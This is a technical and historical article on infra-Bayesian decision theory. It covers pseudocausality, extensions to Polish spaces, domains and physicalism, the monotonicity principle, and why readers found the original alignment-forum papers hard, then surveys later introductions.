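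Gelb's version of pseudocausality separates these cases. It requires that there be an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that any policy whose possible outcomes are all consistent with $\pi^*$ is also optimal. This is more permissive than the 2020 condition, which the empty-box problem violates. In that problem, the 2020 condition would add outcomes for a suboptimal policy, but these are better than the policy's real outcomes and so do not change its worst case. Gelb proves that under the new condition, the model's optimal value converges to that of the original problem as the discount factor approaches 1. Policies that are optimal for the model in this limit are also optimal for the original problem.

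The convergence can be slow. Suppose Omega fills box B with probability $\varepsilon$ even when it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it full. In a single episode, an agent that would take only box B on seeing it full has the same worst case as one that always takes both. But Murphy can't keep making the false prediction over many episodes, because each time the box might be full and the agent's choice would then contradict the prediction. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, Gelb's model gives this agent a worst-case average reward of about 0.02 over two episodes, 0.63 over a hundred and 0.96 over a thousand. The agent that always takes both boxes stays at 0.01. For small $\varepsilon$, the shortfall after $n$ episodes is about $0.37/(\varepsilon n)$ once $n$ is well above $1/\varepsilon$. If Omega erred only once in a million times, it would take about 37 million episodes to guarantee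 an average within about 0.01 of the best.

An agent using *functional decision theory* chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone computes or predicts that output. This theory gives the best answer in all of Gelb's examples, including the one with the perfect predictor. Gelb regards the infra-Bayesian approach as an approximation to functional decision theory, with the advantage that a learning agent can run the approximation as code. A simulated agent for Newcomb's problem followed in 2026.

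## Extensions to larger spaces, domains and physicalism, 2020 to 2022

The infradistributions of August 2020 require a compact space of outcomes. The space of destinies is compact when there are finitely many actions and observations, but the positive integers and the real line are not, so an agent could not use these infradistributions to represent a belief about how many days a repair will take. In December 2020 Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to larger spaces. In March 2021 they extended it to the data types of computer programs, and in November 2021 to beliefs about which computations the universe carries out.

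### Beyond compact spaces

A *Polish space* is a space whose topology comes from a metric with two properties: any sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space, and some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. The real line is Polish, with the fractions as the countable set, and so are the integers and every compact metric space.

Without compactness Murphy may have no worst choice, as with the reward of $1/n$ for observing the integer $n$. Appel and Kosoy therefore added a condition called *compact almost-support*. For every $\varepsilon>0$ there must be a compact set $C$ such that any two reward functions $f$ and $f'$ that agree on $C$ satisfy

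$$|h(f)-h(f')|\le\varepsilon\,\|f-f'\| .$$

For credal sets, this is the tightness condition in Prokhorov's theorem. Suppose the observation is the number of tosses a coin needs to land heads, and the probability of heads is anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The chance of needing more than ten tosses is at most $2^{-10}$, so the integers from 1 to 10 can serve as $C$ for $\varepsilon=0.001$. The condition rules out an agent so ignorant that it knows only that the probability of heads is positive. No finite set works in that case, because Murphy can pick a coin that almost certainly needs more tosses than any number in the set.

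Appel and Kosoy also let reward functions take any bounded real values, whereas the August version had restricted them to values between 0 and 1. This makes signed measures unnecessary, because a constant can offset the negative part of a measure only while rewards stay below a fixed limit. With arbitrarily large rewards, only a-measures remain. Upper completion then just means raising constants, and a minimal point is an a-measure whose constant can't be lowered. Appel had spent a month trying to make the old range work with the new constructions before abandoning it. The December version requires more topology than the August one, but its convex sets are easier to picture.

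### The named types

The types of infradistribution differ in the mass $\lambda$ and the constant $b$ of their minimal points.

| Type | Minimal points | Effect on values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homogeneous | $b=0$ | $h(af)=a\,h(f)$ for $a\ge0$ |
| 1-Lipschitz | $\lambda\le1$ | Changing $f$ by at most $c$ changes $h(f)$ by at most $c$ |
| Cohomogeneous | $\lambda+b=1$ | $h(1+af)=1-a+a\,h(1+f)$ for $a\ge0$ |
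| C-additive | $\lambda=1$ | $h(f+c)=h(f)+c$ |
| Crisp | $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$ | $h(af+c)=a\,h(f)+c$ for $a\ge0$ |
| Sharp | All distributions on a compact set $C$ | $h(f)=\min_{x\in C}f(x)$ |

In a cohomogeneous infradistribution, any probability that is missing counts as a reward of 1, as in Gelb's fuzzy version of the theory.

In Ellsberg's urn, the player's belief starts out crisp, but updating on the announcement "not yellow" changes its type. If yellow would have paid 0, the updated value is $f_r+2\min(f_b,0)$. This is the smaller of $f_r$ and $f_r+2f_b$, neither of which has a constant, so the belief is homogeneous. If yellow would have paid 1, the updated value is the smaller of $\tfrac13f_r+\tfrac23f_b$ and $\tfrac13f_r+\tfrac23$. In both, the weights and the constant add up to 1, so the belief is cohomogeneous. If yellow would have paid 1/2, the belief has neither property. For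 payoffs between 0 and 1, the homogeneous and cohomogeneous beliefs still act like single distributions, so a player with such payoffs never uses the distinctions that come with the wider range of rewards.

The bandit results of 2024 to 2026 associate each arm with a credal set, so they require only the crisp type of infradistribution.

### The semidirect product

The product of two infradistributions lets Murphy's second choice depend on the first outcome, but Murphy's options at the second step are always the same. The *semidirect product* lets the options differ too. Let $h$ be a belief about a first outcome $x$, and let $K$ assign to each $x$ a belief $K(x)$ about a second outcome $y$, varying continuously with $x$. Then

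$$(h\ltimes K)(f)=h\big(x\mapsto K(x)(y\mapsto f(x,y))\big).$$

Suppose a machine is worn with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. If it is in good order, a part it makes passes inspection with a probability between 0.9 and 1. If it is worn, the probability is between 0.4 and 0.8. What is a bet worth that pays 1 if the part passes? We start with the second step, where the worst cases are 0.9 for a good machine and 0.4 for a worn one. At the first step Murphy makes wear as likely as possible, and the value is

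$$0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.4=0.75 .$$

For a bet that the part fails, the worst-case values at the second step are 0 without wear and 0.2 with wear. Murphy now makes wear as *unlikely* as possible, so the value is $0.1\times0.2=0.02$.

When all the beliefs are credal sets, their semidirect product is rectangular in Epstein and Schneider's sense, because Murphy can combine any first-step distribution with any second-step ones. The set for Ellsberg's urn isn't rectangular, so some beliefs about two steps are not semidirect products. Appel and Kosoy proved the more limited result that a semidirect product remains one after an update.

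Appel and Kosoy proved that repeating the construction infinitely many times gives a belief about destinies if the kernels are C-additive. The result is similar to the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem for ordinary kernels. Without C-additivity, adding a later step can change the value of rewards already settled by an earlier one. For example, a reward of 0.5 from the first step might be worth 0.6 once the second is included.

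In a robust bandit, Murphy chooses from the pulled arm's credal set in every round, so the learner's belief about the whole run is a repeated semidirect product. But because the choice has the same form in each round, one can describe it without the general theory. Polish spaces are also unnecessary if the outcomes lie in a closed, bounded set of vectors, which is compact.

### Ordering beliefs by how much they constrain

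Could a computer work with infradistributions? Appel approached this question through domain theory, which Abramsky and Jung (1994) set out in a handbook chapter, *Domain Theory*. A domain is a set with an order in which $x\sqsubseteq y$ means that $y$ contains all the information in $x$. It has to meet three conditions:

- It has a lowest element, which contains no information.
- If every two members of a collection have an upper bound in the collection, then the whole collection has a least upper bound.
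- Every element is the least upper bound of the elements that approximate it. An element $x$ approximates $y$ if any such collection whose bound reaches $y$ already has a member above $x$.

Histories and destinies together form a domain if longer histories rank above the shorter ones they continue. The empty history is lowest, and an infinite sequence of histories, each continuing the one before, has a destiny as its least upper bound.

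Edalat and colleagues order credal sets by reverse inclusion, with the set of all distributions at the bottom. If an agent learns that a coin's probability of heads is within 0.1 of one half, then within 0.01, and so on, its credal sets shrink, and their least upper bound is their intersection. Two disjoint credal sets have no upper bound. In terms of functionals, $h$ is below $h'$ if $h(f)\le h'(f)$ for every $f$.

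Appel proved that infradistributions preserve the limits of increasing sequences of reward functions, which are the only limits domain theory requires. They don't always preserve other pointwise limits. Suppose we know nothing about a number between 0 and 1, so that the value of $f$ is its minimum. Let $f_n$ equal 1 except for a V-shaped dip that starts at 0, reaches its lowest value of 0 at $2^{-n}$, and ends at $2^{-n+1}$. Then $f_n$ converges to 1 at every point, since $f_n(0)$ is always 1 and the dip eventually lies to the left of any positive number. But every $f_n$ has value 0, while the limit has value 1. By Lebesgue's dominated convergence theorem, this can't happen with a single probability distribution.

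Domain theory is also attractive because it handles self-reference. *Recursive Types via Domain Theory* (Grodin, 2023) explains that programming languages let people define types by equations that no set can satisfy. For instance, no set with more than one element is the same size as the set of all functions from itself to itself. Domain theory admits only continuous functions and can build solutions in stages. In the equation $D\cong D+D$, the sum places two copies of $D$ side by side above a new lowest element. If the construction starts from a single point, its first four stages have 1, 3, 7 and 15 elements, and its limit is the infinite binary tree together with its infinite branches.

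Now suppose that Alice has a belief about the weather and about Bob's belief, which is of the same kind as hers. If $S$ is the domain of weather states and $\Box$ stands for "infradistributions over", the type $B$ of such beliefs should satisfy

$$B\cong\Box(S\times B).$$

Appel showed that the 1-Lipschitz infradistributions over a domain of a standard, computer-friendly kind form another domain of that kind, so equations like this one have solutions. The space of single probability distributions over a domain may lack the structure that the method needs. Sets of distributions keep more of that structure, because any two sets have a greatest lower bound, the closed convex hull of their union. The theorem shows that beliefs about beliefs make mathematical sense, but not that Alice could learn a good one.

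Others have used domains for ordinary probability. *Domains and Stochastic Processes* (Mislove, 2018) aims to replace Polish spaces with domains and recasts Skorohod's representation theorem, a classical theorem on random variables, in those terms. Appel's work requires a lot of background, including general topology, order theory and some category theory. The proofs in *Infra-Domain proofs 1* (Diffractor, 2021) also cite many results from a textbook by number. Readers interested only in the bandit results can skip this material.

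### Beliefs about which computations run

Strange hypotheses can look simple to an agent that describes the world through its own observations. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), by Ogren, gives the example that a constant of nature will double as soon as every pixel of the agent's camera shows the same colour. This hypothesis is short when stated in terms of the camera's output but very long when stated in terms of physics. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Kosoy and Appel introduced in November 2021, removes the fixed boundary between agent and environment. It treats the agent as one program among many, located wherever the universe runs its code.

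A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of *computational universes*, each of which lists an output for every program. Most of these lists are wrong, but an agent that hasn't done the calculations can't tell which. For a given physical world, let $\alpha$ be a set of computational universes that nothing in that world can tell apart. If all members of $\alpha$ agree on a program's output, the program runs in that world. If some members give 63 as the answer to 7 × 9 and others give 42, then nothing in that world depends on the answer, and the program that computes it hasn't run.

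The *bridge transform* takes a physicalist hypothesis and adds the variable $\alpha$. Its main test is that the hypothesis must still allow the result when the true computational universe is replaced with any other member of $\alpha$, without changing the physical world. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a screen shows the output. A world with output 0 and "0" on the screen fails the test if $\alpha$ contains both outputs, because the hypothesis rules out an output of 1 with "0" on the screen. In this world $\alpha$ can therefore contain only the output 0, which means that the program runs.

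The connection can also be partial. Suppose a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1 and 0.3 if it outputs 0, and the agent has no probabilities for the output. The total variation distance between the two cases is 0.6, and the bridge transform then implies that the program runs with probability at least 0.6. The method requires Knightian uncertainty about outputs, because if the agent assigns them definite probabilities, the transform implies that more or less every program is always running.

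To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which its own program follows the policy on the histories it actually experiences. Its reward depends on which programs run and what they output. The 2021 definitions use only finite sets, so they need less topology than the earlier extensions, but their notation has many layers.

### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform gives only a lower bound on what runs. In the screen example, the program must run. If the screen were blank, the transform would allow the program either to run or not to run. Kosoy and Appel wanted this because a closer look at the world might always reveal some small feature that depends on the program.

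Murphy can therefore add running programs at will. Suppose an agent earns 1 if a certain program never runs and 0 if it does. In the worst case the program runs somewhere unseen, so the agent gets 0 no matter how it acts. In general, every reward function has the same worst-case values as one that never decreases when more programs run. Under this *monotonicity principle*, an agent cannot prefer that a computation not run. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse.

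David Matolcsi objected to the principle in 2023. It forbids preferences that people seem to have. Most people, for example, would rather that a computation amounting to torture did not run at all. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to help align AI with human values, because the theory cannot express some of those values.

Kosoy regards the conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory. The 2021 post offered several possible answers, beginning with the one its authors found most plausible. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make them so. The formalism may be wrong. People may never be certain that death is final, in which case preferring death to some kinds of life reflects a belief in possible afterlives. Or one could accept the principle. About a year later, Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew still required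 "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

Ogren presents a revised version and credits the mathematics to Kosoy. Its *conservative* bridge transform starts from the cases in which as little as possible runs, so a hypothesis can now imply that a program is not running. This removes the monotonicity principle, and a selfish agent with several copies no longer has to judge its situation by the best-off copy alone.

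Ogren acknowledges in a footnote that the repair has a drawback. A more precise hypothesis can introduce a possibility that a vaguer one excluded. Suppose there is one physical state and one program with two possible outputs. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the conservative transform implies that the program does not run. If its hypothesis is that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program runs. The original transform never introduces possibilities in this way. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021 and expected that losing this property would interfere with learning.

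It is hard to judge whether it does without a theory of learning for physicalist agents. Kosoy has sketched one in which agents learn facts about computable mathematics, because traps make it impossible in general to learn which physical hypothesis is true. Ogren nevertheless calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining hole, and lists a suitable definition of regret among the things still to be worked out. The bandit results do not depend on any of this, because their learners pull arms and observe outcomes across the usual boundary between agent and environment, and so need neither version of the bridge transform.

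## Why readers found the papers hard, 2020 to 2023

Physicalism is the hardest part of the theory, but readers had trouble long before they reached it. In the August 2020 introduction, Diffractor and Vanessa warned of a "math textbook issue", because the new concepts build on one another and nobody could take them in at a single sitting. They offered to host a group reading on a chat server and answer questions there.

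### What readers reported

Adam Shimi, who wrote a guide to the posts in January 2021 with help from both authors, called them dense and textbook-like. Shimi thought the intuitions were well explained, but found the posts hard because the theory was complex and its links to earlier research were mentioned briefly or not at all. Shimi consulted about twenty Wikipedia pages while reading and still wasn't sure of understanding every result.

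In March 2022 Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, advertised in *Job Offering* for someone to help communicate the theory. Demski considered infra-Bayesianism very promising but had spoken to several people who "bounced off" the existing write-ups, and was tempted to call this experience nearly universal. Demski had worked carefully through the first three posts and reviewed the notes more than once, but still could not apply the concepts with confidence. The person hired would write new explanations from scratch and help with a textbook and exercises.

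The comments under the advertisement are similar. One reader gave up after four posts, went back to a later one hoping for a summary, and still could not say in words what an inframeasure was. Another, who had a background in mathematics and an earlier interest in rigorous alignment work, also gave up. A third asked whether the beta and gamma distributions, two standard families of ordinary probability distributions, were infradistributions because their shape depends on parameters. Someone later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire and to any output, and was told that it had.

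Nobody surveyed readers, and this evidence is biased towards those who struggled. An advertisement describing a communication problem attracts people who have had it, and people who read the posts easily had little reason to comment. Some of the testimony is also second-hand. Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, told a forum of category theorists that AI safety had a few advanced frameworks accessible only to a small number of people, but Rogers had heard of infra-Bayesianism only the day before and was passing on the advertisement.

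Reports from people who spent weeks on the papers are stronger evidence. David Matolcsi, who has a background in pure mathematics, spent three and a half months on a research fellowship with Kosoy as mentor. At the end, Matolcsi did not claim to understand the material in detail, and reported Kosoy's estimate that only three people in the world fully understood the sequence.

Votes and comments provide a rough check on what readers said about themselves. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Infra-Bayesianism*, lists the introduction with 111 points and 62 comments. The next five main posts have between 22 and 41 points each and 37 comments in all. The five posts of proofs from August 2020 have 8 points each and no comments. Demski's advertisement has 130 points, more than any of them. These numbers don't measure reading, because people vote for posts they haven't finished and finish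 posts without voting. But they are consistent with readers liking the idea and stopping when the mathematics began.

### Prerequisites and the order of presentation

Demski said an applicant would mainly need topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis, with reinforcement learning theory as a bonus. The definition of an infradistribution uses all four main subjects.

| Part of the definition | What a reader must already know |
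| --- | --- |
| A set of sa-measures | Signed measures, and how they split into positive and negative parts |
| Closed | The weak topology, which determines the sequences whose limits the set must contain |
| Its minimal points are a-measures | Why minimal points exist, which takes a compactness argument or Zorn's lemma |
| Equivalently, a concave functional | The Hahn-Banach and Riesz theorems |

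Shimi pointed out that most of this is unnecessary if there are only finitely many outcomes. With $n$ outcomes, an sa-measure is a list of $n+1$ numbers, $(m_1,\dots,m_n,b)$, and the value of a reward function $f$ is the dot product of that list with $(f_1,\dots,f_n,1)$. With a single outcome, the sa-measures are the points of the plane with $b\ge0$ and $m+b\ge0$, which form a wedge, and the a-measures are the quarter of the plane where both numbers are nonnegative. "Closed" then has its ordinary geometric meaning. A reader who knows linear algebra could learn the main definitions this way before studying infinite destinies.

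The prerequisites explain why many readers gave up, since few people on a general forum are functional analysts, but not why mathematicians also found the papers hard. Matolcsi had the training, and presumably so did the commenter who had some enthusiasm for rigorous alignment work.

The general case came before the simple one, which may have hurt both groups. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy described a hypothesis as a convex set of probability distributions. Filan, who had read the posts, could not see how this matched the cones of sa-measures in them, and asked whether the minimal points of a cone were the convex set. Kosoy replied that the convex sets were the simplest type of infradistribution, which one of the latest posts had named "crisp". The August posts had no name for this case, although most readers would want to start from it. For a credal set, only three of the seven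 conditions on an infradistribution need checking, namely that the set is nonempty, closed and convex. The other four hold automatically once the set is upper completed.

In episode 14 of the podcast (Filan, 2022), Kosoy described working in the opposite direction, starting with the strongest simplifying assumptions that still leave something nontrivial to prove, then removing them one by one. The posts present the result of that process and omit the early steps.

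The papers started with the general objects because conditioning every member of a credal set can reverse an agent's plans. But Kosoy told Filan in 2021 that an agent with credal sets can also choose its whole policy in advance and follow it without updating. In the comments under Demski's advertisement, Kosoy went further and doubted that the update rule had been necessary. Good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice, and Kosoy's early work on them pointed to a class even narrower than the crisp infradistributions. If that is right, the learning results did not need the part of the theory that deterred the most readers.

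Several commenters asked for introductory material that they found missing. One wanted a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages that gave up some generality to convey the main insight. Another suggested a text consisting only of examples. A third thought a section of a 2021 post on the "cosmic ray problem" deserved its own post or even a sequence, written for bright school students. This would first show how the other approaches fail, then work slowly through a calculation in which the new approach succeeds.

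### Length and changing names

LessWrong estimates 239 minutes of reading for the six main posts and 153 for the five posts of proofs, or about six and a half hours in total. Length alone is a weak explanation for the difficulty. *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, the first technical post, has 41 points, while Matolcsi's critical review of the theory has 109, and the estimated reading time for each is 29 minutes. The shortest proof post takes 14 minutes, the same as the introduction, and received no more comments than the longest one.

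The estimates are also far too low for anyone who wants to follow the argument. Before making *Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a 2022 video series for beginners, its creators spent a combined total of about 400 hours learning the theory, roughly sixty times the estimate for all eleven posts.

Readers spend their hours looking things up, because each post relies on the details of earlier ones. Shimi found it confusing that *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* never explicitly says whether the sets it assigns to policies are infradistributions, the central objects of the previous post. To find out, a reader has to compare the conditions on belief functions with the earlier list of conditions on infradistributions. Some correspond directly, but others make sense only after Nirvana is introduced later.

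Readers who persisted also found the vocabulary changing.

| In the posts of August 2020 | In later writings |
| --- | --- |
| Sa-measures | A-measures, once rewards could take any bounded value (December 2020) |
| No name for the simplest case | Crisp infradistribution, given by a credal set |
| Belief function | Law |
| Nirvana, with infinite reward | Missing probability, which counts as reward 1 |

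Some of these improvements are large. In a later review of the introduction, one of its co-authors wrote that Nirvana had begun as a "weird hack that happens to work" and now followed naturally from more elegant mathematics. The co-author also said they could by then explain much of the theory from scratch better than the existing posts did, and mentioned plans for a "living textbook" that would keep up with new results. Meanwhile, the old posts stayed unchanged, and Filan's question about cones of sa-measures came three months after the December post had made sa-measures unnecessary.

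The terminology could make even a direct answer to a puzzled reader hard to follow. Under the advertisement for a communicator, Kosoy explained that physicalism seemed to work better with cohomogeneous infradistributions than with crisp ones, while considerations about learning suggested affine ones. To understand this, a reader must already know what cohomogeneous and crisp infradistributions are, and that affine ones are credal sets defined by linear equations.

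The posts were already hard to read before the changes, which can only have made the problem worse. Shimi's guide, which covers only the August posts, calls them dense. The introduction now opens with a note from its authors, who no longer recommend the sequence to beginners because its notation is obsolete and it is "not optimized for pedagogy". They instead recommend one of the introductions that others have written since.

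### Publishing on a forum

Kosoy told Filan that more or less all of this work appears on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research. The 2020 posts did not need a referee's approval, although Diffractor and Kosoy thank one person for making the drafts much more comprehensible and two others for help with editing.

A referee might have caught the missing reference to a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler, which already contained an equivalent of the infra-Bayesian update rule. The introduction reports that a search for a "good update rule for a set of environments" failed, which made more general objects necessary. Kosoy credited the 1993 paper with the rule in 2022. That paper described beliefs as orderings of actions and had neither a-measures nor concave functionals. An economist who knew it would have recognised the problem at once and could have treated the new posts as a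 translation with additions. Without the reference, such a reader had to work out the connection alone, and Shimi complained about implicit links of this kind.

The format misled some readers into thinking that the sequence explained an established theory. One commenter under Demski's advertisement searched for the textbook and the conference talks, which didn't exist, and realised only on returning to the first post that this was original research. Another pointed out that a sequence of posts is hard to improve gradually, and proposed a wiki where readers could merge and polish the existing explanations.

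Refereed mathematics is often as terse as these papers, and it rarely comes with a comment section where the author answers questions. Peer review might have led to the missing references being added and to consistent notation, but it probably would not have produced a version that someone without functional analysis could read.

### How hard the ideas are

The central idea, preparing for the worst distribution in a set, is easy to state. Several people who had given up on the posts understood this much from the podcast. One said the first interview was the first thing on the subject they had not given up on.

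The next step is harder, even with every term explained. In the thread under the advertisement, a short and clear reply described infradistributions as a generalisation of sets of distributions that has a good update rule, but its writer added in brackets that they were forgetting why one can't simply update every distribution in the set. Kosoy answered that the reason is dynamic consistency. This point is easy to lose, whatever the notation, because it conflicts with a habit people learn from ordinary probability, which is to ignore what would have happened in cases that an observation has ruled out.

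*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) is harder still. It summarises the bridge transform as extending a hypothesis to "physically manifest facts about computations". To understand that phrase, a reader must work with the variable $\alpha$, a set of possible lists of program outputs. Even five programs that each answer yes or no have $2^5=32$ possible lists of answers, and so $2^{32}$ sets of such lists, more than 4 billion. After the transform, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions over those sets, combined with the physical states. Matolcsi struggled to calculate even the simplest toy example, and doubted that a good theory needed so many layers.

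### Did readers doubt the results?

People will learn hard mathematics if they expect it to be worth the effort, so the posts may have lost readers because the results seemed too weak to justify the work. The best argument for this explanation is in Matolcsi's February 2023 review.

The formulas in the posts were mostly definitions, theory-building and conjectures. Because the posts opened with ambitious problem statements and followed them with many formulas, Matolcsi had assumed that the formulas solved a large part of the problems. Matolcsi could very rarely point to a desirable property that someone had proved for infra-Bayesian agents and that was false or unproved for AIXI. The theory did not yet address how to reduce the enormous amounts of data and computation that a very general agent needs, and it was not designed to deal with traps. It seemed to improve on classical learning theory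 for nonrealizable problems, though Matolcsi couldn't tell by how much. It did well on Newcomb's problem and similar problems. The questions behind physicalism were interesting, but Matolcsi considered it a failed framework because of the monotonicity principle.

In the review, Matolcsi also doubts that a theory of ideal agents would help with real ones. Matolcsi grants that such theories can be useful. A perfect chess player never falls for the four-move checkmate that catches beginners, so one can predict that a strong player won't either, without studying the player's brain. But the first AI systems able to defeat humanity might be only about as capable as Napoleon and the bomb designer Edward Teller combined, with the added ability to copy themselves. Napoleon had goals and changed his mind when the evidence changed, but a precise theory of how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian optimisers differ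 would not have helped the British generals predict his movements.

Matolcsi advised newcomers to attack the problems in their own way first and to read the posts later, if at all. In the review, he warned mathematicians in particular against choosing the subject because it is the most mathematical approach to alignment, as he had done. He did not blame the two authors, whose output he considered impressive for a few years' work on very hard questions.

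In a later exchange, Kosoy objected to the claim that physicalism had produced no results, since the original article contains theorems, though not major ones. Matolcsi conceded the point but distinguished a theory's internal results from its answers to outside questions. Complex analysis has beautiful results about its own functions, but it won wide interest because it also settled questions such as how the prime numbers are distributed. In Matolcsi's view, infra-Bayesianism had many internal results but, apart from Newcomb's problem, hardly any external ones.

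Kosoy answered that the line depends on the question one starts from. If the aim is a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that includes infra-Bayesianism, a theorem about infra-Bayesian agents is already relevant to that aim. Regret bounds for bandits are toy results, but they may be necessary steps towards much stronger bounds, and a strong enough bound would be evidence that an algorithm satisfying it was close to general intelligence. Kosoy was comfortable with a research programme that went a long time without practical applications. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it gives an outsider little help in deciding whether to spend several months studying it.

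However, Matolcsi's own observations do not fit the idea that most readers gave up because the results were weak. Matolcsi thought that people generally believed the theory had achieved more than it had. One group of young researchers wrote to ask whether it could already combine competing scientific theories into a single model. Readers with that impression could not tell what the theorems were, so they did not leave because they had judged them weak. Filan had likewise heard from people who kept putting the posts off because they looked mathematical and the benefit of reading them was unclear. The mathematician who gave up before Demski's advertisement also said it was hard to tell whether the theory was worth the time without already knowing what it was about.

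Doubts about the results explain better than the difficulty of the papers why someone who had worked through them might then leave the subject. Matolcsi planned to look into other approaches first, and hoped that in a year or two someone would report whether the theory had produced stronger guarantees.

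## Introductions and courses, 2021 to 2026

Adam Shimi published the first guide to the posts, *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, in January 2021. About a dozen other introductions, courses and exercise sets had followed by July 2026. Each writer had to decide how much mathematics to assume, and whether to start from general infradistributions or from plain sets of probability distributions.

Shimi wrote for people who intended to read the original posts, and filled in history that the posts mention only briefly. The theory developed partly from *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It guarantees that no feasible betting strategy can win unlimited money from the forecaster, even if the true probabilities are not among the forecaster's hypotheses. In *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*, Kosoy extended this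 approach to hypotheses that describe only some property of the truth. Infra-Bayesianism extends it further, from forecasts to actions and rewards. The rest of the guide gives an overview of the definitions from August 2020 and works through one sequence of them that leads to Newcomb's problem. It omits most of the proofs, but Shimi thought a detailed reading could still take a whole afternoon.

### Explaining the worst-case rule

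The March 2021 interview on AXRP assumes only some familiarity with probability. Kosoy starts with an interval of probabilities for a single event, moves on to convex sets of distributions, and then explains why updating calls for something more general. The odd and even bits are swapped partway through her main example, but a careful listener can correct this. She also explains why Nirvana has infinite reward. If a false prediction is a contradiction, the set of distributions over what happens next is empty, and the minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) opens with the basics again.

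*Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (Larsen, 2022) is written for readers who do not want to start with the mathematics. In its opening example, the world consists of two bits, and a Bayesian agent gives probability zero to the world (1, 1). If that is the true world and the agent sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain that the second is 0. An imprecise hypothesis can fix the first bit as 1 and leave the second open. (Larsen swaps the bits here and describes the distributions in which the second bit is 1.) The post then uses payoff tables to apply the maximin rule, over a set of environments, to three versions of Newcomb's problem. Larsen calls any convex set of distributions an infradistribution, and mentions the constant in an a-measure only in reply to a comment.

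Some readers disputed Larsen's argument that an agent is too small to store a hypothesis that includes itself. One pointed out that programs called quines print their own source code, and that an agent can store a compressed description of a world that contains it. A small agent can't store a description of every possible world, but it needs only a description of the actual one. This objection defeats the argument from size but not Kosoy's argument from computing time, which Larsen also gives.

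Another reader asked which environments belong in $E$. If all of them do, the agent has to act as if it lived in the worst possible world. Larsen replied that in Newcomb's problem $E$ contains one environment for each policy, and that the agent has many hypotheses, each with a probability. The second point, which the post had left out, resolves the worry.

The same misunderstanding came up under other posts. Kosoy answered one reader that an infra-Bayesian agent does not plan for an imminent stroke, because it can learn a hypothesis that puts an upper limit on the probability of a stroke. Diffractor answered a similar question about a meteor. Suppose pulling a lever is worth 0.7, or 0 if a meteor strikes, and saying goodbye to one's family is worth 0.1 either way. If the agent's only hypothesis allows both a strike and no strike, the lever's worst case is 0 and the agent says goodbye. If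 the agent instead gives that hypothesis a probability of 5%, and gives 95% to a hypothesis that rules out meteors, the lever is worth 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 and the agent pulls it.

In April 2023, two months after his critical review, Matolcsi posted *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism*. He describes a hypothesis as a law that Murphy, the adversary, has to obey, which makes clear that Murphy's power has limits. He also justifies convexity in one step, by pointing out that adding averages to a set never lets Murphy make the outcome worse for the agent.

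A reader asked Matolcsi whether such a pessimistic agent would do worse than a Bayesian in ordinary conditions, where nobody is trying to harm it. Matolcsi agreed that the pessimism was probably unnecessary, but said that no real agent could be fully Bayesian. The laws of an infra-Bayesian agent can be less detailed, though Matolcsi suspected they would still need more detail than is feasible.

### Three explanations of the a-measure

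An a-measure is harder to explain than the worst-case rule because its constant refers to outcomes that an observation has ruled out. Three introductions treat it very differently.

On AXRP, Kosoy says that the mass represents how probable the agent's present situation was at the start, and the constant represents the expected reward in the situations that did not arise. Her example is counterfactual mugging, in which the agent is asked to pay $100 if a coin lands heads and can win $1 million if it lands tails.

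After heads, the a-measure in which Omega foresaw payment has a mass of 1/2 and a constant of 500,000 dollars, so paying is worth 500,000 − 50 = 499,950 dollars. If Omega foresaw a refusal, the constant is 0, and refusing is worth 0. An agent that only conditioned on heads would refuse, because paying loses 100 dollars and refusing loses nothing.

Filan then asked whether someone who converts to infra-Bayesianism in mid-life should start the worst-case calculation at birth or at the conversion. Kosoy answered that they should choose the policy that looks best from birth, given what they have done since. Her update rule does this automatically, because it takes account of the agent's behaviour in other situations.

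This explanation conveys the purpose of both numbers in a few sentences but gives no procedure for calculating with them. Ellsberg's urn also requires the constant, though nobody predicts anything there, but the explanation's example involves a predictor, so a listener might conclude that the constant matters only when someone predicts the agent. Shimi's main example, Parfit's hitchhiker, has the same drawback. In it, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the traveller is the kind of person who will pay on reaching the city.

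*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (Kirchner, 2022) aims to explain the update with pictures and high-school mathematics. In its example, someone looking for a phone in a dark room has two guesses about its location, each a bell-shaped curve, and assigns no probabilities to the guesses. A red light blinks near one of them. Kirchner applies the 2020 update to both curves, first with $g=0$ and then with $g=1$, where $g$ is the function that describes the excluded outcomes. With $g=0$, the worse a curve predicted the light, the more it shrinks. The pictures explain the mass of an a-measure well because they show that the update keeps a record of which guess did better.

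When $g=1$, the constant appears. Kirchner spreads it over the room and adds it to the curves, and the curve that predicted the light badly rises sharply. Kirchner concludes that a very cautious agent follows the light but never discards the alternative.

That conclusion is backwards. The function $g$ gives the reward the agent would have received if the light had not appeared, so $g=1$ means a perfect outcome in that case. A larger constant also makes a guess less attractive to Murphy, who wants the lowest total. Suppose the two guesses assigned probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the light, and one way of searching now has an expected reward of 0.5 under either guess.

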